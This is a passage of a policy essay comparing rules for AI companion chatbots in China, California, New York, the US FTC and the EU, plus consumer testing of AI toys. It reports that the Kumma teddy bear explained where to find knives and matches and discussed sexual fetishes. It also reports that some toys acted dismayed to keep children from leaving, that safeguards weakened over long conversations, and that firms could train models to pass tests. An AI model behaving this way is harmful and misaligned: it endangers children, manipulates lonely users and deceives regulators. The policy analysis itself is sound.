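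Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments", but state media confirmed that the reason was compliance. The companies haven't said which rule they couldn't meet. It could plausibly be the ban on virtual partners for minors. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, a Bloomberg report, lists virtual boyfriends and girlfriends among the most popular custom characters, and a general app with hundreds of millions of users surely has many teenagers among them.

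Custom characters are also difficult to test because users can create more of them than any company could assess. ByteDance directed Doubao users to a separate companion app, where it can apply the rules to fewer people. But a lonely person can still talk to the ordinary Doubao every night, and the rules may not cover Doubao if ByteDance presents it as a general assistant.

### Four other approaches

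| Rule | Testing before release | Reporting | Conduct during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Safety assessment at launch, with no set test for dependence | To the provincial regulator | Yes |
| California's SB 243 | No | Yearly from July 2027, on suicide prevention | Yes |
| New York's companion law | No | No | Yes |
| US Federal Trade Commission's orders | No | One set of answers from each company | No |
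| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, for the most capable models | To the EU's AI Office | Ban on harmful manipulation |

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number is hard to interpret because it rises both when more users are in distress and when the operator gets better at noticing them.

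New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. They must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and then at least every three hours. A company can comply with either state's law without testing whether people grow dependent on its product.

辛 (2026) argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* that both laws differ in principle from China's draft. In this account, American law lets users decide how close they want to be to a chatbot and intervenes only in extremes such as suicide, while China regulates the relationship itself. This slightly overstates the contrast, since both states also require reminders unrelated to suicide.

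In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after release. The orders didn't require the companies to run any new tests. The answers go to the FTC, so outsiders learn about them only if the agency publishes its findings.

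The EU's AI Act bans manipulating people, or exploiting their age or disability, in ways that seriously distort their decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also requires evaluations, including adversarial testing, of the most capable general-purpose models. Its voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers should assess before release. This is the strongest duty to test in the table, but the code is mainly concerned with influence over large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI's 2024 persuasion trial would be relevant evidence under the code, but a model that is bad at changing votes could still be very hard for a lonely person to give up.

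According to JCOTS, legislators in over 30 US states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Virginia had passed neither of its two bills and had sent both for study. Most of the recent state laws address dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten include specific provisions for minors.

### Talking toys

American toy makers must have their products tested for hazards such as lead and small parts before sale, but in 2025 no federal rule required testing what a talking toy says. That November, the consumer group US PIRG published its own tests in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Its researchers bought four AI toys but couldn't fully test one of them. They asked the toys about dangerous objects and sexual subjects, and said that they had to leave.

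FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, which ran on GPT-4o, explained where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. Some of the toys acted dismayed when a tester said goodbye. The safeguards tended to weaken as conversations went on. The testers were adults and held only a few conversations, so the results show what the toys could say, but not how often a child would hear it or how a child would react.

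FoloToy suspended sales and announced a safety audit, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. Within weeks FoloToy was selling the bear again, after what it described as a week of review and testing. The company apparently fixed the crudest faults in that week, which suggests that it could have found them before the first sale. But a week is too short to learn whether a child grows attached to the bear.

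China's measures would probably cover a toy like Kumma. They require the provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, including by voice, and forbid it from obstructing the exit by continuing the interaction. A developer could test this in an afternoon by saying goodbye to the toy 200 times in different ways and counting how often it tries to keep the conversation going.

### Whether the law should require tests

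JCOTS makes the fullest case for legislation. It finds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing, and that AI companies haven't shown enough commitment to checking safety voluntarily. It also cites social media, where voluntary promises largely failed and a lack of public data delayed action. On this argument, the law should make companies disclose what they know even before scientists agree on the harm, because otherwise nobody outside the companies can settle the question.

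Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by 郭, expects China's measures to move companies away from maximum immersion and towards healthier products with clear limits. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) find the measures' definitions unclear and want to go further, by assessing risk in advance and considering users' mental condition when deciding who is vulnerable.

The best objection to a legal duty to test is that nobody agrees on what to measure. JCOTS itself acknowledges that there is little population-wide evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm. If a law set a passing score, companies could train their models to pass the test, and users might be no better off. The objection is weaker if the law only requires companies to run a test and publish the method, the number of conversations and the result, because that would help researchers find out which measures predict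 harm.

Another objection is cost. The Straits Times reports that some companies warn that rigid rules would impede innovation. The burden would be heaviest for small firms, because China's assessment at launch applies to providers of every size. In the trial of a new voice model sketched earlier, paying the participants would alone cost roughly ten times the highest Chinese fine, which ByteDance could afford but a company with three employees could not. Regulators could require only inexpensive automated tests at launch and reserve trials with people for services above a certain size. China already uses a similar approach, requiring extra assessments once a service passes certain user thresholds.

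Users can also lose products they value. Stanciuc reports protests over the loss of chat histories in the Chinese apps. Qwen's users were to lose access to their agents' settings and past conversations, while Doubao kept the data available until October 15. The measures require providers to let users copy their chats and to announce a shutdown in advance where possible, but a copy doesn't restore the character they talked to. To find out whether its rule does more good than harm, a regulator would also have to ask these users a few months later whether they see more of their friends, have moved to another chatbot or are lonelier.
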